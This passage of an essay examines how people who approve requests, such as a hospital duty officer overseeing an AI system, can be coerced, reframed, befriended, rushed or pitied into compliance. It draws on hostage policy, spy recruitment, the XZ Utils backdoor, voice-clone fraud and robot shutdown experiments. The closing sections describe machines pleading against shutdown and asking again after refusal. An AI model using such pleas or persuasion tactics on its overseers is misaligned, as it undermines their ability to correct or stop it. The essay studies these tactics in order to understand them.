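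For a single decision, then, it may matter little whether the threat comes from an adversary or an accident. But the critics explicitly set aside whether giving in encourages further coercion, which matters a great deal to an overseer. Giving in doesn't make accidents such as rockfalls more likely, but attackers can learn who gives in. Jim's case is unusual because the captain was going to shoot all twenty before Jim arrived, so a reputation for refusing would have saved nobody. If the captain had rounded them up only because he knew Jim would do as he asked, Jim's reputation for complying would have put them in danger.

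### The price of a reputation for giving in

The best decision in a single case can be a bad policy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that complying with an attacker's demand causes 10 units of harm. Refusing brings a 0.5 probability that the attacker carries out a threat that causes 30 units, so its expected harm is 15. An officer who faces this choice once should comply. Refusing would cause less expected harm only if the probability were below one in three.

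Now suppose that attackers try six times a year if they know that the hospital complies, and once a year if they know that it refuses. Complying costs 6 × 10 = 60 a year and refusing costs 1 × 15 = 15, so the hospital does much better by refusing. The advantage disappears if refusal still attracts four attempts a year, because 4 × 15 is also 60. In general, refusal pays when

attempts under refusal × probability × harm < attempts under compliance × cost of complying.

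With these figures, refusing is worthwhile only if a reputation for it deters more than a third of the attempts. If the attackers always carried out their threats, each refusal would lead to a loss of 30, and refusing would no longer be worthwhile at two attempts a year.

No single officer sees these yearly totals. On any given night, the officer compares 10 with 15 and reasonably complies, but over a year these decisions add up to a loss of 60 for the hospital. This is a good reason for someone who can see the whole year to set the policy in advance. The policy could be a fixed rule, perhaps with a duress signal that lets an officer secretly report a threat.

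The calculation depends on attackers knowing and believing the policy. They must also be creating the danger to get the approval, and must have a reason to give up or go elsewhere when they expect a refusal. An attacker who can write to a thousand hospitals at almost no cost has little reason to skip the strict ones.

Accidental outages happen just as often at a hospital that refuses as at one that complies. If the officer can't tell them from manufactured ones, refusing costs 5 more than complying in each accidental outage, so nine a year would cancel the saving of 45.

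### Do kidnappers stop when governments refuse to pay?

Governments have tried this policy on kidnappers for half a century. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) traces the American version to an answer President Nixon gave at a press conference. Terrorists holding diplomats in Sudan had demanded the release of prisoners including Robert Kennedy's assassin, and Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and hours later murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general policy, on the premise that concessions encourage more kidnapping.

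The evidence for that premise is weak. A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* looked back over 45 years and reported that more recent research also casts doubt on deterrence. Brian Michael Jenkins, the RAND adviser who wrote it, had already called the evidence "meager and unconvincing" at a 2014 conference, according to The Times of Israel. He still thought states had sound reasons to refuse terrorists' demands.

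Some research does support refusing concessions. Political scientists who analysed political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 found that kidnappers more often took citizens of the eight countries, mostly in Europe, that they identified as known to make concessions. Jenkins's review also acknowledges a study that concluded American ransoms would have prompted more kidnappings. Such comparisons are difficult because governments may pay in secret, kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until later, and some countries have more aid workers and journalists in dangerous places.

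The evidence about what happens to the hostages is better. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, eight in ten EU hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* concludes that a no-concessions policy puts hostages at greater risk and finds no clear evidence that the policy makes Americans less likely to be kidnapped.

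If policy explained the whole difference between the American and EU figures, 75% of hostages would not be freed under refusal, compared with 20% under concessions. Refusal would then have to prevent about 73% of kidnappings to leave the same number of people unfreed. But policy can't explain the whole difference, since a group might kill Americans for propaganda whatever Washington offered. The calculation also leaves out what terrorists do with the ransom money, though New America estimates that ransoms made up no more than 4% of the income of the Islamic State group (ISIS) in 2014.

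A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a reputation for refusing will deter a third of its attackers. It might deter more, because an online attacker can choose targets by their known policies more easily than a kidnapper can on a road at night, or fewer, because sending another message takes so little effort. Nobody seems to have measured this for people who approve requests.

### Helping the people without meeting the demand

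Refusal also raises a question of fairness, because the people who suffer from it seldom decide on it. *Can States Resist Migration Blackmail While Protecting Migrants?* (Sharp, 2025) examines states that threaten to send migrants to a neighbour's border unless they get unrelated concessions. In 2010 Muammar Gaddafi made such a threat when he demanded five billion euros from the European Union (EU). In 2021 Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, encouraged migrants to travel through his country towards Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, probably to get the EU to lift sanctions. Those countries tightened their borders, suspended asylum procedures and pushed migrants back. Monitors have documented 88 deaths at the border between Poland and Belarus since September 2021.

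Sharp accepts that states have a real interest in resisting blackmail, but argues that the migrants' interests in safety and protection weigh more. Closing the border puts the burden of the state's resistance on migrants, who are not to blame for the blackmail. A country that forces people back into danger is also harming them, which is harder to justify than failing to help. By comparison, taking in a few thousand more refugees would burden each citizen only slightly. A respondent in a debate published by the Migration Policy Centre broadly agreed with this criticism of how states have reacted.

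Sharp grants that a state which lets the migrants in remains open to the same threat next year, but separates the decision to admit them from the decision to give the blackmailer what it asked for. Governments tend to treat these as one decision, but a state can admit people and still refuse the concession. It can also make itself harder to blackmail, for instance by sharing responsibility for refugees fairly with other states. Sharp points out that the EU gave its neighbours much of their leverage by paying them to hold migrants back.

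The duty officer can separate the decisions in the same way. Patients who need correct doses tonight have a strong claim to them, and it would be hard to tell them they must go without in order to discourage an attack next spring. But their claim is to the right dose, and opening the records to the AI system is only one way to provide it. The officer could keep the records closed, have nurses check the charts by hand and bring in the on-call pharmacist. Moral coercion works only if the coercer has blocked every way of avoiding both harms, and an attacker in a hurry may have overlooked one.

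The officer can find another way more easily if the hospital has prepared one. If nurses have up-to-date paper copies of the medication charts, they can work around an outage for a night. Otherwise, anyone who can crash the pharmacy software has roughly the leverage over the officer that Gaddafi hoped to have over the EU.

### The same request in the overseer's own moral language

Causing a real emergency is difficult and risky. It is easier to leave the facts unchanged and describe the request so that it seems to follow from values the overseer already holds. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call this moral reframing and studied it as an honest way to persuade political opponents.

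People rarely appeal to an opponent's moral values unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9% appealed to conservative values. Conservatives did no better when asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States. Arguments that did appeal to the other side's values worked better. Conservatives supported universal health care more after reading that uninsured people spread disease, an appeal to purity, than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals were more willing to support high military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people get ahead.

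Later tests have had mixed results. In a 2018 study of the 2016 American presidential election, Jan Voelkel and Feinberg found that conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading a criticism based on loyalty than after one based on fairness. The reverse was true of liberals and Hillary Clinton. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of changing views on climate change with 51,224 people in 60 countries. One was a message about loyalty, authority and purity, values that conservatives tend to stress. Three of the eleven raised both belief in climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum, but the moral message was not one of them. Reframing evidently works for some issues and audiences, but an attacker could not rely on it.

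These experiments measured opinions on public questions, and no participant had to approve anything. An overseer may be harder to sway because a rule applies to the request, but the attacker has only one person to study. Recruiters of spies have long looked for a target's ideology for much the same reason.

Reframing can be honest and considerate, as when a technician explains a software fix to a nurse in terms of patient safety and to an accountant in terms of cost, and both explanations are true and relevant. It becomes manipulative when it appeals to a value that the overseer holds but the request does little to serve. An attacker who wants access to the medication records might tell an officer who cares about equality that night patients wait longer than day patients for corrections. The attacker might tell an officer who prides herself on following rules that the access policy exists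 to keep records accurate, and that leaving an error in place until morning violates its spirit.

Both statements could be true, but neither is a reason to let an AI system change every record on the ward. The officer can check the request by restating it without moral language, as permission for a named system to alter specific records for a set number of hours. If the request no longer seems worth approving, the moral language was probably the main reason it had seemed persuasive. In a real outage, restating the request would not remove the moral pressure, because even the plainest description would include patients who need the right dose.

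## How spies and fraudsters use conviction, gratitude and urgency

Spy recruiters and phone fraudsters exploit many of the same decent motives, but at very different speeds. A recruiter may spend a year as somebody's friend before asking for a secret, while a fraudster posing as a grandson in jail needs the money before the grandmother thinks to call his parents. An adversary could try either approach on the hospital's duty officer, by befriending them over months of night shifts or calling at five in the morning with an emergency.

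### Two theories of why people spy

Intelligence officers traditionally sum up the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (mostly blackmail) and ego. Petkus (2010), in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*, cites a source that describes MICE as a former KGB acronym. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces its appearance in print to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected. A recruiter using MICE looks for debts, causes, guilty secrets and wounded pride.

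Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, argued that MICE leads recruiters to treat agents as flawed people who need controlling, and that it does not explain well why some agents keep spying for decades. Burkett proposed replacing it with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to say yes.

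| Principle | The human tendency | How a recruiter can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should return favours | Help with a visa, then ask for something small |
| Authority | People defer to those who seem powerful or expert | Hint at the backing of a great government |
| Scarcity | People want what may soon be unavailable | Present spying as a brief chance to act on one's beliefs |
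| Commitment and consistency | People want their actions to match what they have said and done | Get agreement to a harmless idea and build on it |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like or resemble | Find shared interests, flatter, become a confidant |
| Social proof | People look to others to see what is right | Mention admired people who made the same choice |

MICE covers conscience only under ideology and has no obvious category for gratitude. A recruiter who applies Cialdini's principles can use almost any quality that makes a person pleasant to work with.

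Burkett illustrates the difference with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to make a single sale for $50,000. Under MICE, his motive was simply money. But Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, told Ames that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of virtually every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so he may have polished it. If it is roughly right, his show of concern got the KGB far more information than it had paid for.

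### From a first favour to a first betrayal

CIA officers learn to recruit in stages. They spot someone with access to secrets, assess what that person wants, develop a relationship and only then ask them to spy. The officer then trains the recruit, meets them regularly and eventually hands them over to another officer.

Care and conscience matter most while the relationship is developing. Trainers tell new officers to always bring food and drink to a meeting, usually without explaining why. Burkett explains this by reciprocation, meaning that people who accept hospitality feel they owe something. Help with a visa or advice on a minor problem works the same way and gives the officer a reason to call again.

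The officer's first request is meant to be almost harmless. Burkett's classic example is an internal telephone directory, which isn't public but hardly seems secret. Handing it over makes the next request easier, and Burkett says this need not be preparation for blackmail. A person who has already "shared data" for the good of two countries can see further sharing as more of the same. Meanwhile the officer tries to become one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who seems to understand the agent, so that stopping would mean letting down a friend.

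The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, followed this path closely. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, describes how Bergersen met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman secretly working for a Chinese official, at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking of retiring and wanted a well-paid consulting job, and Kuo said he was setting up a firm that would suit him. Kuo took him to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas, including the gambling. Kuo first asked for publicly available reports, then for restricted and classified ones, and claimed they were going to Taiwan. A hidden FBI camera later filmed Kuo tucking folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anybody found out. Kuo promised only to take notes, then copied out large parts of a document in a restaurant while Bergersen waited in the car.

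Money was the main motive in that case, but friendship made the requests seem natural, and the false story about Taiwan made complying seem less disloyal. Noggle's question about relevance would have helped here. Bergersen had reason to be grateful for the dinners, at least until he learned what they were for, but that gratitude was not a good reason to hand over a classified document.

Burkett's most dramatic example of consistency comes from the Korean War. Chinese interrogators got captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then had them write out, expand and defend the admission. Some eventually confessed on film to war crimes that never happened. Burkett says threats and torture did not produce these confessions. But Albert Biderman, whose research he cites, also described isolation, exhaustion and threats in the camps, so the airmen's wish to be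 consistent was probably only part of the explanation.

On a hospital ward, the same sequence could begin with a colleague who covers the duty officer's shifts and brings coffee. The colleague asks for the ward's phone list, then for help with a locked account, and months later for access to the medication records. The officer might immediately refuse that last request if it came from a stranger.

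### Ana Montes and spying from conviction

Ana Montes needed little persuading. In 1984 she was a paralegal at the US Department of Justice and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, and she was angry that her government supported the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a fellow student who secretly worked for Cuba asked her to meet some friends who supposedly wanted Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. Jim Popkin, who wrote a book about Montes, told the espionage podcast SpyCast (2023) that the student, Marta Velazquez, had become practically Montes's best friend.

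The friends turned out to be one Cuban intelligence officer. Over dinner in New York that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba via Madrid and Prague, and later that year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She spied there for sixteen years, winning awards for her official work, until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. A judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison. CubaBrief's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight* (2023) reports her release.

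Montes said she would have refused pay. The Condor Years, a website that discusses Popkin's book, reports that Cuba helped with her student loans and a laptop but otherwise paid her nothing. She told investigators that a "sense of moral obligation" had driven her, and repeatedly said that the Cubans had come to her. She felt she could not decently refuse to help people in danger once someone had asked her. Later, the relationship itself became a reason to continue: "I couldn't give up on the people I was helping."

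Velazquez deceived her by concealing who the friends were. The request to translate newspapers also turned her political opinion into a personal duty that was legal and kind. After that, each step could look like a more effective way of helping the same people. This was not moral coercion in Bazargan's sense, because the Cubans had not started the war in Nicaragua to recruit her. Her anger was also not necessarily out of proportion to the war.

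Investigators agreed that a misguided sense of morality had played a part in Montes's spying, but said she was also motivated by an immature, self-serving wish to retaliate against authority. Montes insisted that the Cubans had not steered her towards the DIA. Her own lawyer, however, had said during plea negotiations that they had, and that they had helped with her application. That contradiction is a good reason not to rely entirely on her account of her motives.

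Employers could not have caught her just by looking for strong opinions. Most of her fellow students and professors shared her view of the Contras, and her colleagues at the DIA knew her opinion and did not consider it extreme. One employee raised a concern in 1996, but a security review found too little to justify going further.

A recruiter doesn't have to share the target's convictions. Petkus describes Heinz Felfe, a former Nazi who rose to lead counterintelligence against the Soviets in the West German intelligence service while working for the KGB. Communist recruiters had appealed to his hatred of the British and Americans for firebombing Dresden, his home town.

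Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The table shows each person's only or main motive, grouped by when they started. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause before the United States.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
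| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Loyalty to a country or cause has become almost as common a motive for spying as money. Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of offence, such as leaks and illegal exports. These loyalties also include family and national ties, so they are not all matters of conscience.

Of the offenders who started after 1990, 60% volunteered, and friends or family recruited a good share of the rest. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about 24% (60% of the remaining 40%), or roughly 16 people, through the patient professional courtship that Burkett describes.

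Even these figures depend on judgement, as Herbig acknowledges. Coders inferred motives from public sources, and spies who have been caught tend to describe themselves favourably. The data also leave out spies who were never caught. "We only really catch the dumb spies," one counterintelligence official told the Inspector General's team. Ames drew attention by buying a Jaguar and paying cash for a house. Spies like Montes, who take almost no money, do not expose themselves through spending, so the table may understate how many act from conviction.

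### The tired maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as a volunteer. He decided which changes went in, which made him an overseer for a vast number of people.

In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan started sending Collin small, useful improvements. The following spring, other unfamiliar names appeared on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" complained that contributions were going unanswered and wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still looked after a related version of the software. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby and said Jia Tan might take on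 a bigger role.

Ens answered that he was sorry about Collin's health, but that the community wanted more and Collin should consider handing over part of the work. Kumar accused him of choking the project. By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Jia Tan was soon publishing new versions, and did the job competently for more than a year. A version released in February 2024 contained a hidden back door that could have let its creator run commands on a great many servers. A month later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the back door before the compromised versions had spread widely.

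Several of Cialdini's principles fit the case. Collin had reason to be grateful to the one person who was helping, and what looked like several dissatisfied users provided social proof. But complaints like Kumar's work only on someone who feels responsible to users, since a maintainer who didn't care about users could have deleted the emails.

The complaints were also partly true, since contributions were waiting. But an unpaid volunteer who falls behind during an illness has done nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty. The backlog was a reason to find more help, perhaps from people whom others in the field had met, but it had no bearing on whether this contributor deserved the power to publish new versions.

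Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Security researchers generally believe that Kumar and Ens belonged to the same operation, because the accounts had almost no history elsewhere and went silent once the pressure was no longer needed. This inference is reasonable but unproven. It is also hard to know how much the pressure mattered, because Collin was already working with Jia Tan in private and might have promoted such a helpful contributor anyway. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, reported receiving a similar series of emails. The senders wanted urgent updates to a popular project and asked to be made maintainers, though they had contributed little to it before.

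### What tests of the slow methods have found

Experiments support Cialdini's principles, though most tested small favours. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign. Later meta-analyses found that starting with a small request usually has a much weaker effect, and some studies found none.

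Burkett also recommends "rejection and retreat", in which an officer makes a large request and then falls back to a smaller one that looks like a concession. In Cialdini's 1975 experiment, 17% of students agreed to take young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, compared with 50% of those who had first turned down a request to work with young offenders every week for two years. When a German team repeated the study in 2021, the figures were about 34% and 51%. The technique seems to work, but the effect was about half as large as in the original study.

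In a 2017 test closer to fraud, Daniela Oliveira and colleagues spent three weeks sending 158 internet users fake emails that used Cialdini's principles of persuasion. About 43% of the users fell for at least one email, and the most effective principle differed between younger and older people. Clicking a link is a real lapse, but it takes a second and requires no change of loyalty.

No published study seems to have tested the principles in recruiting spies. Burkett argues by reinterpreting past cases. In one, a Soviet officer spied for the CIA partly because his American contact reminded him of his older brother, which counts as both liking and authority. The six principles are so broad that at least one would fit almost any successful friendship. To learn whether using them helps, researchers would need to compare successful recruitments with failed ones, but intelligence services have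 little reason to publish their failures.

One CIA video for Russian officials appeals to conscience by presenting betrayal as a form of loyalty. In it, a fictional intelligence officer remembers his patriotic father and decides to contact the agency for his son's sake. *Poking the Bear*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that two earlier campaigns drew more than 2.1 million views. It is unknown whether any of the videos produced a senior recruit.

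### A relative in danger

Fraudsters have little time to build trust, so they exploit the trust a victim already has in someone they love. In the usual version, a crying caller tells a grandmother that her grandson has crashed a car and is in jail. A supposed lawyer then takes over, asks for bail money at once and may say that her grandson is begging her not to tell his parents. Keeping quiet feels like loyalty to him, but it also stops her from calling his parents, which would expose the fraud.

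*False alarm, real scam* (2025), from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, describes similar tactics by people who impersonate officials. The telephone suits this method because a call raises fear and urgency and makes it harder to think or check. Keeping victims on the line also stops them from talking to a calmer friend or relative.

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Sarah Barrington and colleagues reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These listeners were calm and knew they were in a study, so a frightened parent on a bad phone line would probably do worse.

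In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate committee about a call in which a man demanded a ransom for her fifteen-year-old daughter. She heard sobbing and had no doubt that the voice was her daughter's. While she kept the man talking, other parents nearby made calls and found the girl safe within minutes. Nobody proved that the caller had cloned the girl's voice. DeStefano's account fits the FTC's explanation, since the people who found her daughter were not the ones talking to the caller.

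The same technique works on employees who approve payments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes that criminals clone executives' voices to request transfers. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 135 complaints of business email fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, or about $224,000 per complaint. A duty officer could likewise get a call from someone who sounds like the chief pharmacist, and would need to ring back on a number the hospital already had.

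Official figures for family-emergency fraud are small. The FBI puts losses from "distress scams" in 2025 at just over $5 million, out of almost $21 billion for all internet crime reported to it. The FBI doesn't make clear whether the $5 million covers every distress scam or only those involving AI. Romance and confidence fraud, the wider category that includes distress scams, cost victims $929 million, of which people over 60 lost $584 million.

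Complaints of all kinds that mentioned AI numbered 22,364, with losses of $893 million. This count misses victims who don't realize AI was used, such as a grandmother who still believes she heard her grandson's real voice, and it may include people who wrongly blame AI. The FBI's comparison for older victims has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show whether the problem has grown. Each complaint also gets only one crime type, so a call from a fake grandson and a fake policeman could be counted as government impersonation.

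The FTC recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Impostors posing as businesses or government agencies took about $1.9 billion of that. The rest includes losses to people posing as relatives, but the FTC's announcement gives no separate figure for them. In the FTC's 2023 data, people over 60 were 53% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to someone posing as a friend or relative.

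Adding these totals to the FBI's would probably count some cases twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, as The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains. An FTC official told the newspaper that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. From a survey of more than 5,100 American adults, Gallup (2026) and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that financial scams of every kind cost $68 billion in 2025, over four times the $15.9 billion that people reported to the FTC.

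Estimates of unreported losses depend heavily on assumptions. People over 60 reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that the true figure was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. None of these sources counts the people who heard a crying voice and hung up, so they can't show how often the method works or whether a cloned voice works better than a good actor.

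### Haste, stress and fatigue

Urgency can make people less helpful, although advice about fraud usually assumes that it makes them give in. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were already late. The study was small, but it suggests that haste narrows attention to whatever a person is hurrying towards. An adversary who sets the duty officer a deadline may make the officer focus on the request and neglect other patients, or skip the obvious phone call to check it.

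Researchers have also tested directly whether time pressure changes moral judgements, with conflicting results. In 2011 Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that people who had to answer quickly were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, at least in the hardest dilemmas. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) ran similar tests on more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that time pressure changed neither their answers to such dilemmas nor how much they gave to charity.

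Findings about time pressure can easily mislead, as a large replication shows. In 2012, David Rand and colleagues reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide within ten seconds. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less. About two-thirds of them had missed the deadline, and among participants who followed the time rules, those under time pressure contributed 10 points more. But people who decide quickly may have been more generous to begin with, so the comparison that includes everyone is the fairer test.

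Martin Kocher and colleagues found in 2013 that time pressure made people more cautious in risky choices about possible losses, but didn't change how cautious they were about possible gains. If this applied to overseers, a rushed officer might approve or refuse depending on whether the message emphasized the harm from waiting or the harm from opening the records.

In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 datasets on 1,829 people and found that acute stress made decisions slightly riskier and worse, by about 0.17 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a mistake and practically zero in others. With a shift of 0.26, a typical stressed person would take more bad risks than about 60% of unstressed people.

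The evidence on how stress affects moral decisions is less clear. Farid Youssef and colleagues (2012) stressed volunteers with a public speaking task and found them less willing to harm one person to save others. A smaller experiment by Starcke and colleagues (2011) used everyday moral conflicts and found no overall effect. In both experiments, the stress came from a task unrelated to the decision. In a fraudster's call, the frightening news is also the supposed reason to pay. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce that, because they would have to make volunteers believe that their children were in danger.

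The theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control runs low with use, found little support in two large tests. Twenty-three laboratories tested it on 2,141 people in 2016 and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily have been zero. A second project with 3,531 people found an effect of 0.06. But the tasks lasted only minutes, so the results are weak evidence about self-control at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

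Studies of people at work cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. American doctors were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections as a clinic session wore on, with the odds 26% higher in the fourth hour than in the first.

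Nurses on telephone helplines have a job much like the duty officer's, since they decide alone how urgently a stranger needs help. A Scottish study from 2019 found that the longer they had gone without a break, the more cautious their decisions became, such as sending callers to see a doctor the same day. But a larger analysis of a Swedish helpline, published in 2025, found strong evidence against any such effect.

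Where these studies found an effect, tired people mostly chose the answer that was easier or safer for them. The parole board refused, the doctor prescribed and the nurse referred the caller onwards. An officer at five in the morning might likewise refuse a request, but might approve it if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation.

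## When a machine asks for sympathy

A machine can plead for itself, whereas a fraudster's plea usually concerns someone else, such as a grandson in jail. The person hearing the machine's plea may also be the one who has to switch it off. Researchers have staged this situation with robots since 2007, mostly with scripted lines and student volunteers. Companies now face a similar situation with chatbots that write their own lines and have millions of users.

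### Robots that object to the off switch

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes how each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a small talking robot that suggested moves. The researchers varied whether the suggestions were clever or poor, and whether the robot offered them politely or insisted on its turn. After about eight minutes, a voice on an intercom told the participant to switch the robot off and said this would erase its memory and personality forever, and the robot immediately began to beg.

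People hesitated for 34.5 seconds before switching off the robot when it was clever and agreeable, but for only 11.8 seconds when it was unhelpful and disagreeable. The robot begged in both cases, so the experiment can't show how much the begging added to the delay. An overseer might also hesitate longer before switching off an AI system that has served them well for a year.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, separately tested the effect of a robot's plea. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a humanoid robot. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with the others. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.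 With about half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. With so small a group, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Eight of the 14 who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. One young man said that a good person doesn't want to make anyone or anything feel fear.

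The robot's friendliness had no clear effect on that choice. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who switched off the objecting robot waited longer if it had been businesslike (about 14 seconds) than if it had been chatty (6 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suspect that a sudden outburst from such a machine-like robot confused people. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of sympathy, and confusion may also explain some of the delay in Bartneck's experiment.

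The objection noticeably slowed only people who were fond of both robots and technology. They are probably more likely than others to take jobs overseeing AI systems.

A machine can arouse pity even if it doesn't speak or have a face. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm, which an operator moved as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked them to switch it off so that it wouldn't overheat. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots. Seventeen of those 20 described the shutdown in grim terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off, and only 3 of 20 described it that way. Most said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

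Oberlender and Erel didn't measure whether anyone was reluctant to press the switch, and the students couldn't have known what the shutdown would look like until they pressed the switch. An overseer who has to press it again will know, so the design of the shutdown, which the manufacturer chooses, could affect their willingness to do so. The gentler version made pressing the switch less unpleasant, but it also made the arm seem more likeable, more intelligent and more alive.

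### Asking again after a refusal

An overseer may also face the same plea many times. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) studied this online with 220 people. Each participant saw a picture of a robot that was trying to shop for groceries while its vision failed. In 24 messages, the robot described its latest trouble and asked for help, and the participant clicked yes or no. The story was sad for some participants, funny for others and neutral for the rest.

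The sad story delayed the first refusal, while the funny one made no clear difference. The odds of helping 24 times in a row were 3.29 times as high with the sad story as with the neutral one. Frederiksen and colleagues report this as a probability 3.29 times as high, which overstates the effect. If a hypothetical 20% of people had helped all 24 times with the neutral story, the sad story would have raised that to about 45%.

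Across all 24 messages, however, the sad story did not produce significantly more help than the others. People who refused tended to relent after two or three more messages, whichever story they were reading. Those who read the sad story also did not report more empathy afterwards. An adversary who needs only one approval may therefore gain more from asking again than from finding a sadder story. But participants lost nothing by clicking yes, so some may have been clicking carelessly. The researchers had already excluded 85 of the 305 recruits for failing an attention check.

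### When switching off is a duty

Horstmann's participants were allowed to switch the robot off but didn't have to. Leaving it on harmed nobody, and three of the 14 who did so pointed out that they had been free to choose. People behave differently under firm orders. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment by Bartneck's group, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which participants had to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. The participants were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage as the experimenter urged them on.

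So most overseers would probably follow a clear instruction despite a plea, even if they felt bad about it. Suppose a hospital's bed-planning system starts making strange changes at night, and the duty officer has the power to suspend it. The officer has a clear order if the rules require suspension after any unauthorised change, but if they require it when the risk seems serious, the decision is closer to the loudspeaker's "if you would like to", and a message saying that the system is frightened could make the risk seem a little less serious. Sympathy swayed the professional judges in much the same way when the law left them discretion.

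Nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything if the robot stayed on, but the officer has patients to think about. That should make the plea easier to refuse, though Batson's experiment with Sheri suggests that people can act on sympathy even when others stand to lose.

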